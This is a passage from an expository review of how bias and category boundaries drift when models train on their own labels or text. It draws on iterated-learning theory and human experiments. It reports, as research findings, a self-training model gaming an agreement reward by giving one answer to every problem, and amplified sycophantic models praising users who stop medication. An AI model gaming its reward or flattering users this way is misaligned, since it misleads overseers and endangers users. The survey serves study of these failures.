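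The researchers in these experiments marked the newer model's answer as better every time, without having anyone judge the answers, to imitate users who consistently prefer it. The result therefore applies where a preference stays in the same direction. It also can't show whether drift is additive or self-reinforcing, because either kind would rise and then flatten near the top of a scale that ends at 100.

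Restarting gives less protection when the training data become more skewed, because it resets the weights but not the data. Taori and Hashimoto retrained their image classifiers from scratch in every round, and reset GPT-2 to its original weights. The classifiers' share of "female" labels and GPT-2's repetition under beam search still grew.

### What amplified models write

The text got worse in most of the amplified runs. One model reached nearly the maximum lucky score with answers that were mostly repeated emojis. Models that became more hopeless repeated apologies or echoed the question. Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural deterrent, since people would notice such a model before the trait spread far.

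Continual preference training partly avoided the trade-off. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. The answers also became less predictable as the trait grew, so the models had not settled on one stock reply. This variety collapsed only in three runs with severe loss of coherence.

Sycophancy was an exception even under ordinary fine-tuning. The amplified models stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A pleasant-sounding trait may be harder to notice than one that turns every answer into emojis.

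### Political bias in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that political bias grew in a similar loop. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then produced a new version of each article by continuing its title and each successive passage, and the next model trained on these versions. They repeated this for ten generations and used a separate classifier to judge each article's leaning.

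Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning. The share was 53.7% after training on the balanced real articles, peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so the right-leaning share must have grown almost entirely at the expense of left-leaning articles, few of which can have remained. The growth stopped when this smallest group had nearly run out, which resembles the loss of rare cases in model collapse.

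Several differences in design could explain why this bias grew when most of Roe and colleagues' traits did not:

- GPT-2 generated text deterministically, so it produced the same continuation every time. Roe and colleagues sampled answers at random, which preserves more of the less likely ones.
- The political lean was already in GPT-2, whereas Roe and colleagues taught their models each trait, so a restart brought back a model with little of it. But the chain went well past GPT-2's own 46.8%, so it did not simply return to the original lean.
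- GPT-2 is tiny beside the models that Roe and colleagues used, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

The measurements are also less certain in later generations, because the classifier was trained on articles written by people and the generated text was largely incoherent by the tenth generation. Even the first fine-tuned model produced an article that mostly repeats a few sentences about deportation, and the classifier gave it a 99.6% probability of being centrist.

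Real articles countered the drift. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of them, the right-leaning share was 41.9% after ten generations. Keeping all earlier data gave 42.7%. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though each generation again included 10% of the real articles, which they consider a failure of the remedy. However, all the real articles came from centrist outlets, so the model was moving closer to its human data. The rise is not drift if drift is measured against those data.

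Wang and colleagues argue that bias grows through a different mechanism from the one that degrades the text. They examined 9,216 neurons and found 3,243 whose weights changed along with the bias and 1,033 whose weights changed along with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, while unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 by chance. The groups therefore look unrelated, as they should if the mechanisms differ, but correlations alone can't show which neurons cause either change.

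### When the reward is agreement

A model can also supply the judgments. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model without any correct answers. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. The most common final answer to each problem becomes its pseudo-label.
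3. Every solution that ends in this answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. The model updates on these rewards and labels the next batch of problems.

Each step is in effect a very short generation. On three sets of problems, accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of them it matched the accuracy reached by training with the correct answers. On the third set, which has about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Training for longer on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

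This happens because the reward measures only how often the model's answers agree. Majority voting helps when the most common answer is more likely to be right than a single attempt, but a model that gives the same answer to every problem also earns the maximum reward. For example, if the correct answers to four problems are 3, 8, 12 and 20, a model that always answers 12 earns the maximum but gets only one problem right.

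When Shafayat and colleagues took all the pseudo-labels from the original model and never updated them, training stayed stable and accuracy was about as good. Some of those labels were wrong, but they still differed from problem to problem, so the model could no longer get a high reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Fixed labels pass on the original model's errors, but later models can't change the standard used to score answers.

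A model that labels messages as harmful or acceptable would have the same shortcut. If its only reward were agreement with its own majority vote, it could earn the maximum by giving every message the same label, which would collapse the category. The reward favours neither label, so the outcome would depend on where the model started and how it learned.

Other changes delayed or prevented the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems kept accuracy rising through three passes, even when the researchers identified the easy problems by how often the model's own answers agreed. Holding back 1% of the problems, with correct answers, was enough to show when to stop training. For a harm category, a small set of human-labelled messages could serve the same purpose, provided it included borderline cases.

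The supply of new problems also mattered. When the model trained repeatedly on the 30 problems of a single competition, it settled on one answer to each and then stopped changing, without losing accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that fresh problems keep rewarding the shortcut, while a small fixed set soon leaves no more reward to gain.

### Models that judge their own answers

A self-rewarding language model writes responses and scores them itself. It then trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses, and the updated model does both jobs in the next round. Developers hope the model will get better at judging responses as it gets better at writing them, but nothing outside this process corrects its judgments.

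Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared two ways of finding out which response a self-rewarding model prefers. The first is to ask the model, and the second is to check which response preference training has made more likely relative to a reference model. In three rounds with Mistral 7B, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

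The disagreement on old pairs shows that verdicts often change from one judge to the next. The preference implied by training on those pairs usually matches the previous judge's verdict, so the current judge must disagree with its predecessor about half the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the newer judge may be better, or that judging may not have improved as hoped. Verdicts this unstable would tend to shift a category boundary in inconsistent directions rather than move it steadily, unless they share a bias.

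Length is one such bias. Models that score responses tend to prefer longer ones, and if each round rewards length, responses can keep growing without getting better. Zhou and colleagues reduce the judge's score in proportion to length:

adjusted score = score − α × length

where α sets the size of the penalty. This works because anyone can measure length without asking the judge. A judge's lean towards calling messages harmful is harder to subtract, because measuring it requires an independent view of which messages are harmful.

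Their main remedy is to train the model so that its two kinds of preference agree, and to use only the pairs on which they do. They report a 14% improvement on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds with 4,000 prompts each. In this test, a GPT-4 model compares responses, and the result is corrected for length. The gain is evidence that self-rewarding can help, but it was measured over only three rounds and by another model's preferences. Because the remedy rewards agreement, it could also make a bias that both kinds of preference share more consistent instead of removing it.

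Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved a guarantee for a simplified version of this loop. In their version, the model doesn't score responses as a judge. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Call a prompt a failure if, after T rounds, the model gives its own most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of failures is at most

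1/(γ · δ · √n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n · c))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here n is the number of response pairs per round. κ₀ measures how unsure the first model is. It is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely response. c is the lowest probability of the most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the log probabilities of the two most likely responses.

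The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero throughout, that the family of models includes the ideal result of each update, and that the setting that balances reward against closeness to the previous model is within a certain range. Under these assumptions, the right-hand term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor initial model.

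That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because for given values of c and γ, repetition can at most halve the bound. By definition, c covers every round, including the start, so κ₀ is at most 1/c. The term that repetition removes is therefore never larger than the term that remains.

More importantly for a category, the guarantee covers how confident the model is in the response it favours, not whether that response is correct. A model that calls every message harmful with near certainty would have almost no failures by this measure. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, growing agreement accompanied better answers at first and collapse later, and a bound on confidence doesn't distinguish the two.

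### Ability and group bias over generations

Other experiments tracked how well models perform. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2, a family of language models with published training data. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text and then continued its training on them. The table shows the average score on six standard tests when the model generated this text without a prompt.

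| Round | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 63.6 |

The losses are small and show no sign of speeding up, although three rounds are too few to rule that out. Giving the models a few words or a longer passage of real text to continue did not prevent the decline. For one round with the smaller model, the researchers also selected text by how predictable it was to the model. This did not raise the average, but keeping the moderately predictable text held it at 59.9. Training on a billion tokens of curated real text instead raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so the extra training did not cause the decline.

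Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on information that people build into the pipeline, such as carefully designed prompts and filters. This fits the earlier mathematics experiment, in which unchecked answers made a model worse and a checker made it better. It also fits Roe and colleagues' experiment, in which models that only imitated their own documents showed no runaway growth.

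Bias between groups has both increased and decreased in these experiments. In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on real pictures mixed with pictures from successive generative models, for up to ten generations. They measured whether the classifiers were equally accurate on different subgroups, such as digits in different colours.

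On the coloured digits, a deliberately uneven mix of colours did not quickly make the bias worse. On photographs of everyday objects and animals, classifiers trained from scratch became more even across subgroups by two measures, although one lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Classifiers that started from pretrained weights more often became both less accurate and less even. On a third set of images, where the answer can be guessed from the background, the classifiers came to rely less on the background.

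Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each generation multiplies the bias by a factor that depends on the data, the classifier and the quality of the generated pictures. This factor plays the same role as the multiplier *a* in the equation for the gap. The mixed results suggest that the factor differs between systems, so a finding about one classifier may not apply to another.

### From traits to category boundaries

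None of these experiments tracked which messages successive models would call harmful. The closest is Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with photographs of activities, which tracked the boundary of the category "female". The evidence about the category "harmful" comes from related measures such as personality traits, political slant and accuracy.

A model's personality traits, which describe what it writes, could change separately from the category boundaries it uses to sort cases. A chain of models could grow more misanthropic and give bitter advice without changing its judgment of whether a particular insult breaks a policy. It could also become stricter or more lenient about insults while its tone stayed the same.

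An average trait score can also hide a boundary shift. If the boundary moves from 0.60 to 0.50, only messages between those values get a new label. Suppose one of 12 test questions falls in that range and its trait score jumps from 1 to 100. The average rises by about 8 points, which is below a threshold of 15.

The sycophancy test comes closest to measuring a category boundary, because its questions ask the model to approve or reject a plan. If a model starts approving of a user's decision to stop taking medication, it has changed how it judges that case. But most of the questions describe plainly bad ideas, such as drinking only beer instead of water, so they can show that a model has stopped objecting to anything, but not that it has become slightly more lenient.

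Most amplified traits came with a loss of coherence, but this may not protect a labelling loop from drift either. A labeller outputs a single word or number, and "harmful" looks equally coherent whether it is right or wrong. Without emojis or broken sentences to alert them, people would have to compare the labels with a reference to notice the drift.

These researchers could test this directly with the methods they already use. Each generation would label new, real messages to train its successor, and every model would also label the same set of borderline messages, already judged by a human panel. Some chains could train each generation from the original model and others from the previous generation's model, and chains could start with either a strict or a lenient labeller. If the gap between the strict and lenient chains widened over the generations, the drift would be self-reinforcing.

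## Experiments with chains of learners, human and artificial

In iterated learning, each learner studies examples from the previous learner, then produces examples for the next. Psychologists and linguists have long compared chains of learners that start from different points. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, note that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used such chains as early as 1932 to expose people's hidden biases.

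In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that for one kind of learner, strict and lenient chains converge, whereas self-reinforcing drift would move them apart. The point where they converge depends only on what the learners were inclined to believe before they saw any examples.

### A narrow and a wide category

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the learner sees any data. After seeing data, the learner multiplies each prior probability by how likely the data would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. In the simplest version of the theory, the learner then samples a hypothesis from the posterior, meaning it picks one at random using those probabilities.

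Suppose the category "harmful" has a wide version that includes borderline insults and a narrow version that doesn't. Every learner gives the wide version a prior probability of 0.7. A labeller who holds the wide version calls a borderline insult harmful 90% of the time, and one who holds the narrow version does so 10% of the time. Each learner sees one labelled insult.

- If the label is "harmful", the wide version scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the narrow one 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The learner adopts the wide version with probability 0.63/0.66, or 95%.
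- If the label is "acceptable", the scores are 0.07 and 0.27, and the learner adopts the wide version with probability 21%.

A narrow labeller gives the first label 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time, so 28% of the learners taught by narrow labellers become wide. Of the learners taught by wide labellers, 88% become wide. The table shows many chains that start with a narrow labeller and many that start with a wide one.

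| Generation | Share wide, all-narrow start | Share wide, all-wide start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 88% |
| 2 | 45% | 81% |
| 3 | 55% | 76% |
| 5 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

Both columns settle at 70%, the learners' prior. The prior affects every learner, so it eventually outweighs the first labels, which affect only the next few. The distance from 70% shrinks to about 0.6 of its previous size in each generation, so *a* is about 0.6 in the equation for the gap if the gap is measured from the prior rather than the human reference.

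Under the theorem, a category can contract as well as expand. If the prior for the wide version were 0.3, the same chains would settle at 30%, and a category that started wide would contract.

The 70% is a share of many chains. A single chain never settles, because each new learner may adopt the other version. In this example, a chain stays wide for about eight generations at a time and narrow for three to four. A company that ran one chain could see its category widen and narrow again by chance alone.

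The theorem also requires that all learners have the same prior and that the chain can get from any version to any other. If a single label always revealed which version the labeller held, every learner would copy that version perfectly and the chain would stay where it began.

If half the learners in each generation learn from a person who holds the narrow version, the share of learners with the wide version settles at 40% instead of 70%. Even if people taught everyone, 28% would still adopt the wide version, because one label is weak evidence against a strong prior.

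### The number of labels

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the end point is the same however much data each learner sees, though more data makes the chain slower to reach it. With five labelled insults per learner instead of one, and all learners narrow at the start, 21% are wide after ten generations and 68% after 100. With 20 labels, fewer than one learner in 30,000 switches from narrow to wide in each generation. A pipeline with thousands of labels on borderline cases might therefore never come near the end point the theorem predicts.

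Real categories can have boundaries between these two versions, which allows smaller steps. Suppose people put the boundary at 0.60 on the harmfulness scale, while the learners' prior is a bell curve centred on 0.40. The average boundary in the next generation is then a weighted average of the previous boundary and 0.40, where

weight of the prior = s² / (s² + v²)

Here v is the spread of the prior and s is the typical error in locating the boundary from one batch of labels. If v is 0.10 and s is 0.05, the prior gets a weight of 0.2, and the average boundary falls to 0.56 after one generation and 0.42 after ten. If larger batches reduce s to 0.005, the average boundary is still about 0.595 after ten generations. The prior influences every generation, and its influence is stronger when the labels give less information about the boundary.

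Chazelle and Wang proved that a chain can preserve what the first teacher taught, instead of drifting toward the learners' prior, if each learner trains on slightly more examples than the last. This holds for any set of distinct languages. In the narrow-and-wide example, each extra label cuts the chance of switching by nearly half, so if the number of labels keeps growing with each generation, the chances of switching add up to a finite total. A chain that starts with 20 labels and adds one per generation will almost certainly keep its first version forever.

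### Learners that pick the likeliest version

A learner may instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example, a single label outweighs the prior, so this learner chooses the wide hypothesis after seeing "harmful" and the narrow one after seeing "acceptable". Each learner then copies the previous one with a 10% chance of error in either direction, and the chains settle at 50% wide and 50% narrow, with no effect from the prior.

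That changes if some labels are uninformative. Suppose half of the cases are undisputed, such as bomb instructions, which both versions treat alike. A learner who sees only an undisputed case has nothing but the prior to go on. One who samples becomes wide 70% of the time, but one who picks the likeliest version always becomes wide. Griffiths and Kalish derived the share at which such chains settle:

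share wide = (s + (1 − s) · ε) / (s + 2 · (1 − s) · ε)

Here s is the share of undisputed cases and ε is the chance that a labeller departs from their own version. With s at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, the result is 92%. The formula doesn't include the prior and holds for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9, so even if learners favour the wide version by only 51% to 49%, 92% of them end up with it. Above 0.9, the prior outweighs any single label, and every learner adopts the wide version.

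Researchers often use "bias amplification" in chains to mean this kind of result, in which a slight lean in each learner becomes a large majority. The drift is still not self-reinforcing, because each step is smaller than the last. From an all-narrow start, the share of wide learners rises to 55%, 77% and 86% on its way to 92%. The effect also requires learners to see so few labels that some of them see no disputed cases.

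### Chains of people

Experiments can test whether people behave like these learners. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, taught people made-up words for colours. They ran 30 chains of 13 learners, and each chain used between two and six words. Each learner saw six randomly chosen examples of each word, then labelled all 330 colours in the set. Some of these labels became the examples for the next learner.

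Twenty of the chains started with examples from a random division of the colours. Within a few generations, the words covered coherent blocks of colour that resembled the categories of real languages. The researchers compared the chains' naming systems with the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies name the same 330 colours. From the fourth learner onwards, they found no significant difference between the systems' distance from those languages and the languages' typical distance from one another.

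Any tidy division of colours into blocks would resemble a real language more than a random division would. To check whether this explained the match, Xu and colleagues kept the shape of each final system but shifted it along the range of hues. The match became worse, so the resemblance depended on where the boundaries fell as well as on the regular pattern.

All the participants spoke English, so they might have been reproducing English colour words. The final systems differed more from English colour naming than English speakers differed from one another, but this is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems. The English speakers used six words while most chains had fewer, and systems with different numbers of words can't match closely. The experiment shows that a shared bias shaped the categories, but that bias may include what the participants had learned from English.

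*The evolution of category systems within and between learners* (Ferdinand and Perfors, 2020) used categories closer to a single harmfulness scale than colour, which has several dimensions. Participants saw seashells in ten shades from dark to light grey and learned which of two labels each shade had. The first person in each of 45 chains learned a random assignment, and each later person learned the labels that the previous one had given in a test. A second experiment replaced the greys with colours from blue to purple.

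People turned the random assignments into thresholds. In 40 chains of the first experiment, two people in a row gave the same labels within eight generations. Of these chains, 34 had a single boundary, with one label for the darker shells and the other for the lighter ones. In the second experiment, 36 of 42 chains ended up with a single boundary. In five others, every colour ended up with the same label, so the category had collapsed.

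Chains of people clearly favour simple categories. But the experiment started with random labels, so it can't show whether an existing threshold would shift to include more or fewer cases.

### Why a need to communicate prevents collapse

Human languages are full of distinctions, even though iterated learning alone might be expected to destroy them. A category that covers everything is the easiest to learn, and the next learner will almost certainly copy it correctly.

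Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe a 2015 experiment by Simon Kirby and three co-workers. In some chains, people only learned an artificial language and passed it on. These languages became degenerate, meaning the same word served for many things. In other chains, people also had to use the language with a partner. These languages became compositional, with separate parts of a word standing for separate features of its meaning.

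Structured languages emerged only when learners saw few examples and also had to communicate. Learning from few examples favours regular patterns, because a rule lets learners name things that nobody has shown them. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, describe this structure as the language's adaptation to a "bottleneck", the limited set of examples that each generation passes to the next. The need to communicate rules out using a single word for everything, which would be the simplest pattern, because the listener couldn't tell what the speaker meant.

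Similar results appear in neural networks. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) trained pairs of small networks to name the same 330 colours. In each generation, a new "speaker" network learned from 300 colour names produced by its predecessor. It then played a game with a "listener" network, which guessed the colour from the name, and both received a higher reward for closer guesses. After up to 250 generations, the networks developed naming systems that resembled human ones. This result was less clear when networks learned without communicating, or communicated without new generations.

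Communication may preserve some distinctions and lose others. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), a related study, two language models developed names for items that varied in shape, colour and number. In the most structured language, the ending "-pepi" meant two and "-pitite" meant three, but "ginupepi" referred to both the blue and the orange version of the same item.

A labelling pipeline has a similar safeguard if someone depends on its labels. This can prevent a category from collapsing, but it doesn't necessarily keep the boundary where people put it. A filter that flags every message makes a platform unusable, so its users will notice. A small shift is harder to notice, because a boundary at 0.50 separates messages as cleanly as one at 0.60. Carlsson and colleagues found that many colour systems are also efficient for communication without being like human ones. All the artificial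 systems they generated at random from compact blocks of colour were highly efficient, but 38% were clearly unlike any in the World Color Survey.

### Chains of language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the Bayesian theory to language models. They argue that if all generations share a prior and each picks the most likely hypothesis, the chain converges to a hypothesis with the highest prior probability, at least among nearby alternatives. They also add a step between learning and teaching, in which a test rules out unsuitable hypotheses. The chain then converges to the one with the highest prior probability among those that pass.

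This claim is stronger than Griffiths and Kalish's, which was that the chain's hypotheses centre roughly on the favourite but continue to vary. In the narrow-and-wide example, half of the learners stayed narrow although all of them favoured the wide version. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the theorem to how far real models drift.

In the main experiment, a language model had to work out which objects turn on a light. It read a few examples, wrote a rule, and used the rule to produce examples for the next generation. Each generation was the same model with a fresh prompt, so no weights changed. The researchers introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. This instruction was irrelevant to the puzzle, but it made the model more likely to conclude that the screen did not turn on the light. The bias generally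 grew over generations, and it grew more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence.

Ren and colleagues then compared chains with and without an outside check on whether each rule fitted the eight original examples. Two rules fitted all eight and differed only in the part about the screen. The table gives the results for four models at the end of the chains.

| Model | Examples explained, no check | With check | Biased answer about the screen, no check | With check |
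|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 4.8 of 8 | 7.7 of 8 | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 5.6 of 8 | 7.4 of 8 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 of 8 | 7.5 of 8 | 90% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 of 8 | 6.5 of 8 | 20% | 30% |

The check made the rules more accurate but did not reduce the bias, because the examples couldn't reveal it. This was a success for the researchers, who had chosen the biased answer as their target, but the same result would be a warning sign for a harm category. If a test set contains only slurs and bomb instructions, a chain of models could pass it in every generation while the models' biases shifted the boundary for borderline insults.

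Bias also grew without a misleading prompt. In another experiment, a model repeatedly invented acronyms after reading its own earlier ones. When four of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose from 20% to 94% by the end. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the share rose to just 25%. This filtering prevented most of the drift, but only because the researchers knew which bias to look for.

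Guo and colleagues tested chains in which training changed the models' weights. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two language models from 2023, for ten generations. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the original model on them to produce the next model. They ran every condition five times with different random seeds.

They compared three ways of choosing the training text: keeping all of it, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger language model scored highest. The scores measured whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether it was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The researchers treat this filter as a stand-in for the need to communicate.

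Their main measure was how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For Llama 2, it started at 0.41.

| Text kept | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The rise and fall is the most important result for their theory. Ordinary model collapse should only make the language worse, whereas learners who favour regular patterns could first make it more systematic and then lose distinctions that nothing forces them to keep. The pattern also appeared when the starting artificial text was already very regular, so the first models were not just cleaning up messy data.

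The filter result is less specific to communication. The larger model's judgments came from outside the loop, and earlier experiments showed that outside checks can improve mathematics models without any theory of communication. The filter also had no listener that responded to the text. An evaluator from another model family gave almost the same result, 0.47 after ten generations, so the benefit did not depend on the writer and the judge being related.

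Rare patterns disappeared first. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Rare verb forms such as "wrung" gave way to regular ones such as "wringed" by the third generation, but the common form "went" mostly survived. A harm policy also has unusual cases, such as quoting a slur to report it, and classifiers might likewise lose the rarest of these first. This is a guess, because the experiment measured the structure of language, not judgments about categories.

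Each condition had only five runs, and both models are small and old by current standards. But the differences between conditions are large compared with the variation between runs. The runs on unfiltered text, for example, ended between 0.29 and 0.33. It is less certain whether larger models trained on labels instead of text would behave the same way.

### The prior of a neural network

Griffiths and Kalish define the prior broadly, as everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis. The term therefore applies even to a neural network, which has no list of hypotheses with probabilities attached. For a classifier, the prior includes the network's design, the training method, the initial weights and any written policy in the prompt.

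A network's design and training method alone can strongly affect which categories emerge. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which simple networks learned the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "most" or "at least three". Both examples are monotone, meaning that if five items are enough, so are six. Networks learn monotone meanings more easily, and over 300 generations of ten networks each, random meanings turned into monotone ones. Since a monotone quantifier is a threshold on a scale, networks and people arrived at the same kind of category in this case.

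For a fine-tuned language model, the starting weights are probably the most important part of the prior. The Bayesian theory, like the linear models, therefore predicts that a chain restarting from the same weights should return to the original model's tendencies. Roe and colleagues' restarted chains mostly fit this prediction. The political bias in GPT-2 fits less well, although that training loop did not sample text the way the theorem requires.

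If each generation starts from its predecessor's weights, the prior changes too. Suppose that in the narrow-and-wide example each learner's prior matched the share of wide learners in the previous generation. The posterior, averaged over the labels a learner might see, always equals the prior, so the expected share would stay wherever it was. The share would have no end point to return to, and chance errors would accumulate, as in the earlier loops without human labels. A training method that also pushed the model in a constant direction could carry it past any limit set by the original prior, as continual preference training did for some traits.

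It is also unclear whether neural networks behave more like learners that pick the most likely hypothesis or learners that sample from the possible hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual training method for neural networks can be interpreted as picking the most likely hypothesis, in which case a slight bias could have a large effect. Yet some classifiers reproduce the mix of labels in their training data, which is closer to sampling. Guo and colleagues call the link between fine-tuning and the Bayesian theory a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence, and leave open when fine-tuning approximates sampling.

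Developers can use the method without settling this first. They could run the strict and lenient chains suggested earlier with very few labels per generation, so the prior takes effect quickly. The point where the chains meet would show the direction of the model's bias. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish developed this approach to reveal people's biases. Researchers have since used it on language models, according to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025).

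### One learner or many

When the same model labels the data and learns from them, every generation has the same bias. People have different biases, which would presumably partly cancel out.

In the narrow-and-wide example, suppose half of the learners have a prior of 0.5 for the wide version and the other half 0.9. The average is still 0.7, but the chains now settle at 75%. Learners with the stronger prior respond less to the labels they see, so they change the chain more than the others change it back. Ferdinand and Perfors cite earlier work by Navarro and others, which found the general result that learners with extreme priors have a disproportionate influence.

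Ferdinand and Perfors also compared chains of different people with chains in which one person kept relearning their own answers, much as a model can be trained on its own labels. They expected the mixed chains to produce simpler categories, because only patterns that everyone finds natural can pass through every learner. The mixed chains did produce less varied categories. In the first experiment with shells, 85% of the mixed chains that converged had a single boundary, compared with 56% of the one-person chains. With blue and purple, the figures were 86% and 66%.

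The two kinds of chain differed in more than whether their learners had shared or mixed priors. People who relearned their own answers also had more practice and could remember earlier rounds, which might have helped them preserve complicated patterns. An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of chain, but its participants chose from six ready-made categories, which left less room for their biases to differ. A model that restarts from its original weights has no memory of earlier rounds, so a chain of such models may lose complicated exceptions faster than one person would.

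A group of models doesn't necessarily have the variety of a group of people. The Qwen developers decided labels by a vote among earlier Qwen models, and Ren and colleagues suggest that even separate models may start from similar knowledge if they learned from similar text. Voting removes errors that the models make independently, but not biases that they share. People share biases too, as the colour experiments show. However, developers want a harm category to reflect those human biases, among other things, and the models' biases may be different.

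## Laboratory evidence that people widen a category when its instances become rare

Fresh human labels can keep a category's boundary fixed only if the people who supply them keep applying the same boundary. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that when clear instances of a category became rare, participants often began to include cases they had earlier left out. The researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change, where prevalence is the share of cases that belong to the category. They hoped it might help explain why concepts such as bullying and prejudice have widened.

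### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first study, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the bluer half of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, fell in steps over the next 150, and stayed at 6% for the remaining 650.

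The researchers plotted how often people called each shade blue during the first 200 trials and the last 200. In the stable group, the two curves were nearly identical. In the other group, the later curve had shifted towards purple, so people now called some purple dots blue. Six more studies varied the procedure.

| Study | People | What the researchers did | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
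| 1 | 21 | Cut blue dots from 50% to 6% | Expanded |
| 2 | 39 | Told people that blue dots would become rarer | Expanded |
| 3 | 91 | Asked some people to be consistent, and offered some of them a bonus | Expanded |
| 4 | 37 | Cut blue dots suddenly for some people and gradually for others | Expanded about equally |
| 5 | 22 | Raised blue dots from 6% to 50% | Contracted |
| 6 | 48 | Cut threatening faces from 50% to 6% | Expanded |
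| 7 | 84 | Cut unethical research proposals from 33% to 4% | Expanded |

The bonus in Study 3 was $10 for each of the five most consistent participants. The bonus may have helped a little, because the estimated shift was about 30% smaller with it than in the group that received no request to be consistent. The request alone did not help, and the estimated shift was about 27% larger with it than with no request.

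Study 7 is the closest to content moderation, because participants made moral judgments about written text. They acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. Several hundred other people had already rated the proposals, which the researchers sorted by average rating into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start.

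Widening a category in this way is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A harm policy, like the law on assault, is meant to keep the same standard when violations become rare, so a reviewer who widens the category departs from the policy.

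### Judging each case against recent ones

The proposed explanation is that people judge a case partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, makes this precise. It says that a case's apparent position on a scale depends on two things:

apparent position = w · (place in the range) + (1 − w) · (share of cases below it)

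The place in the range runs from 0 for the lowest case seen to 1 for the highest, and w is the weight a person gives it.

A reviewer might flag messages with an apparent position of 0.60 or more, giving equal weight to a message's place in the range and the share of messages that score lower. If harmfulness scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, both parts equal the score itself, so the boundary is at a score of 0.60. If instead only 6% of messages score above 0.5, a message at 0.42 still has a place in the range of 0.42, but 79% of messages now score lower. Its apparent position is about 0.60, so the reviewer flags it. The boundary has fallen from 0.60 to 0.42, although the reviewer still applies the same rule to apparent positions.

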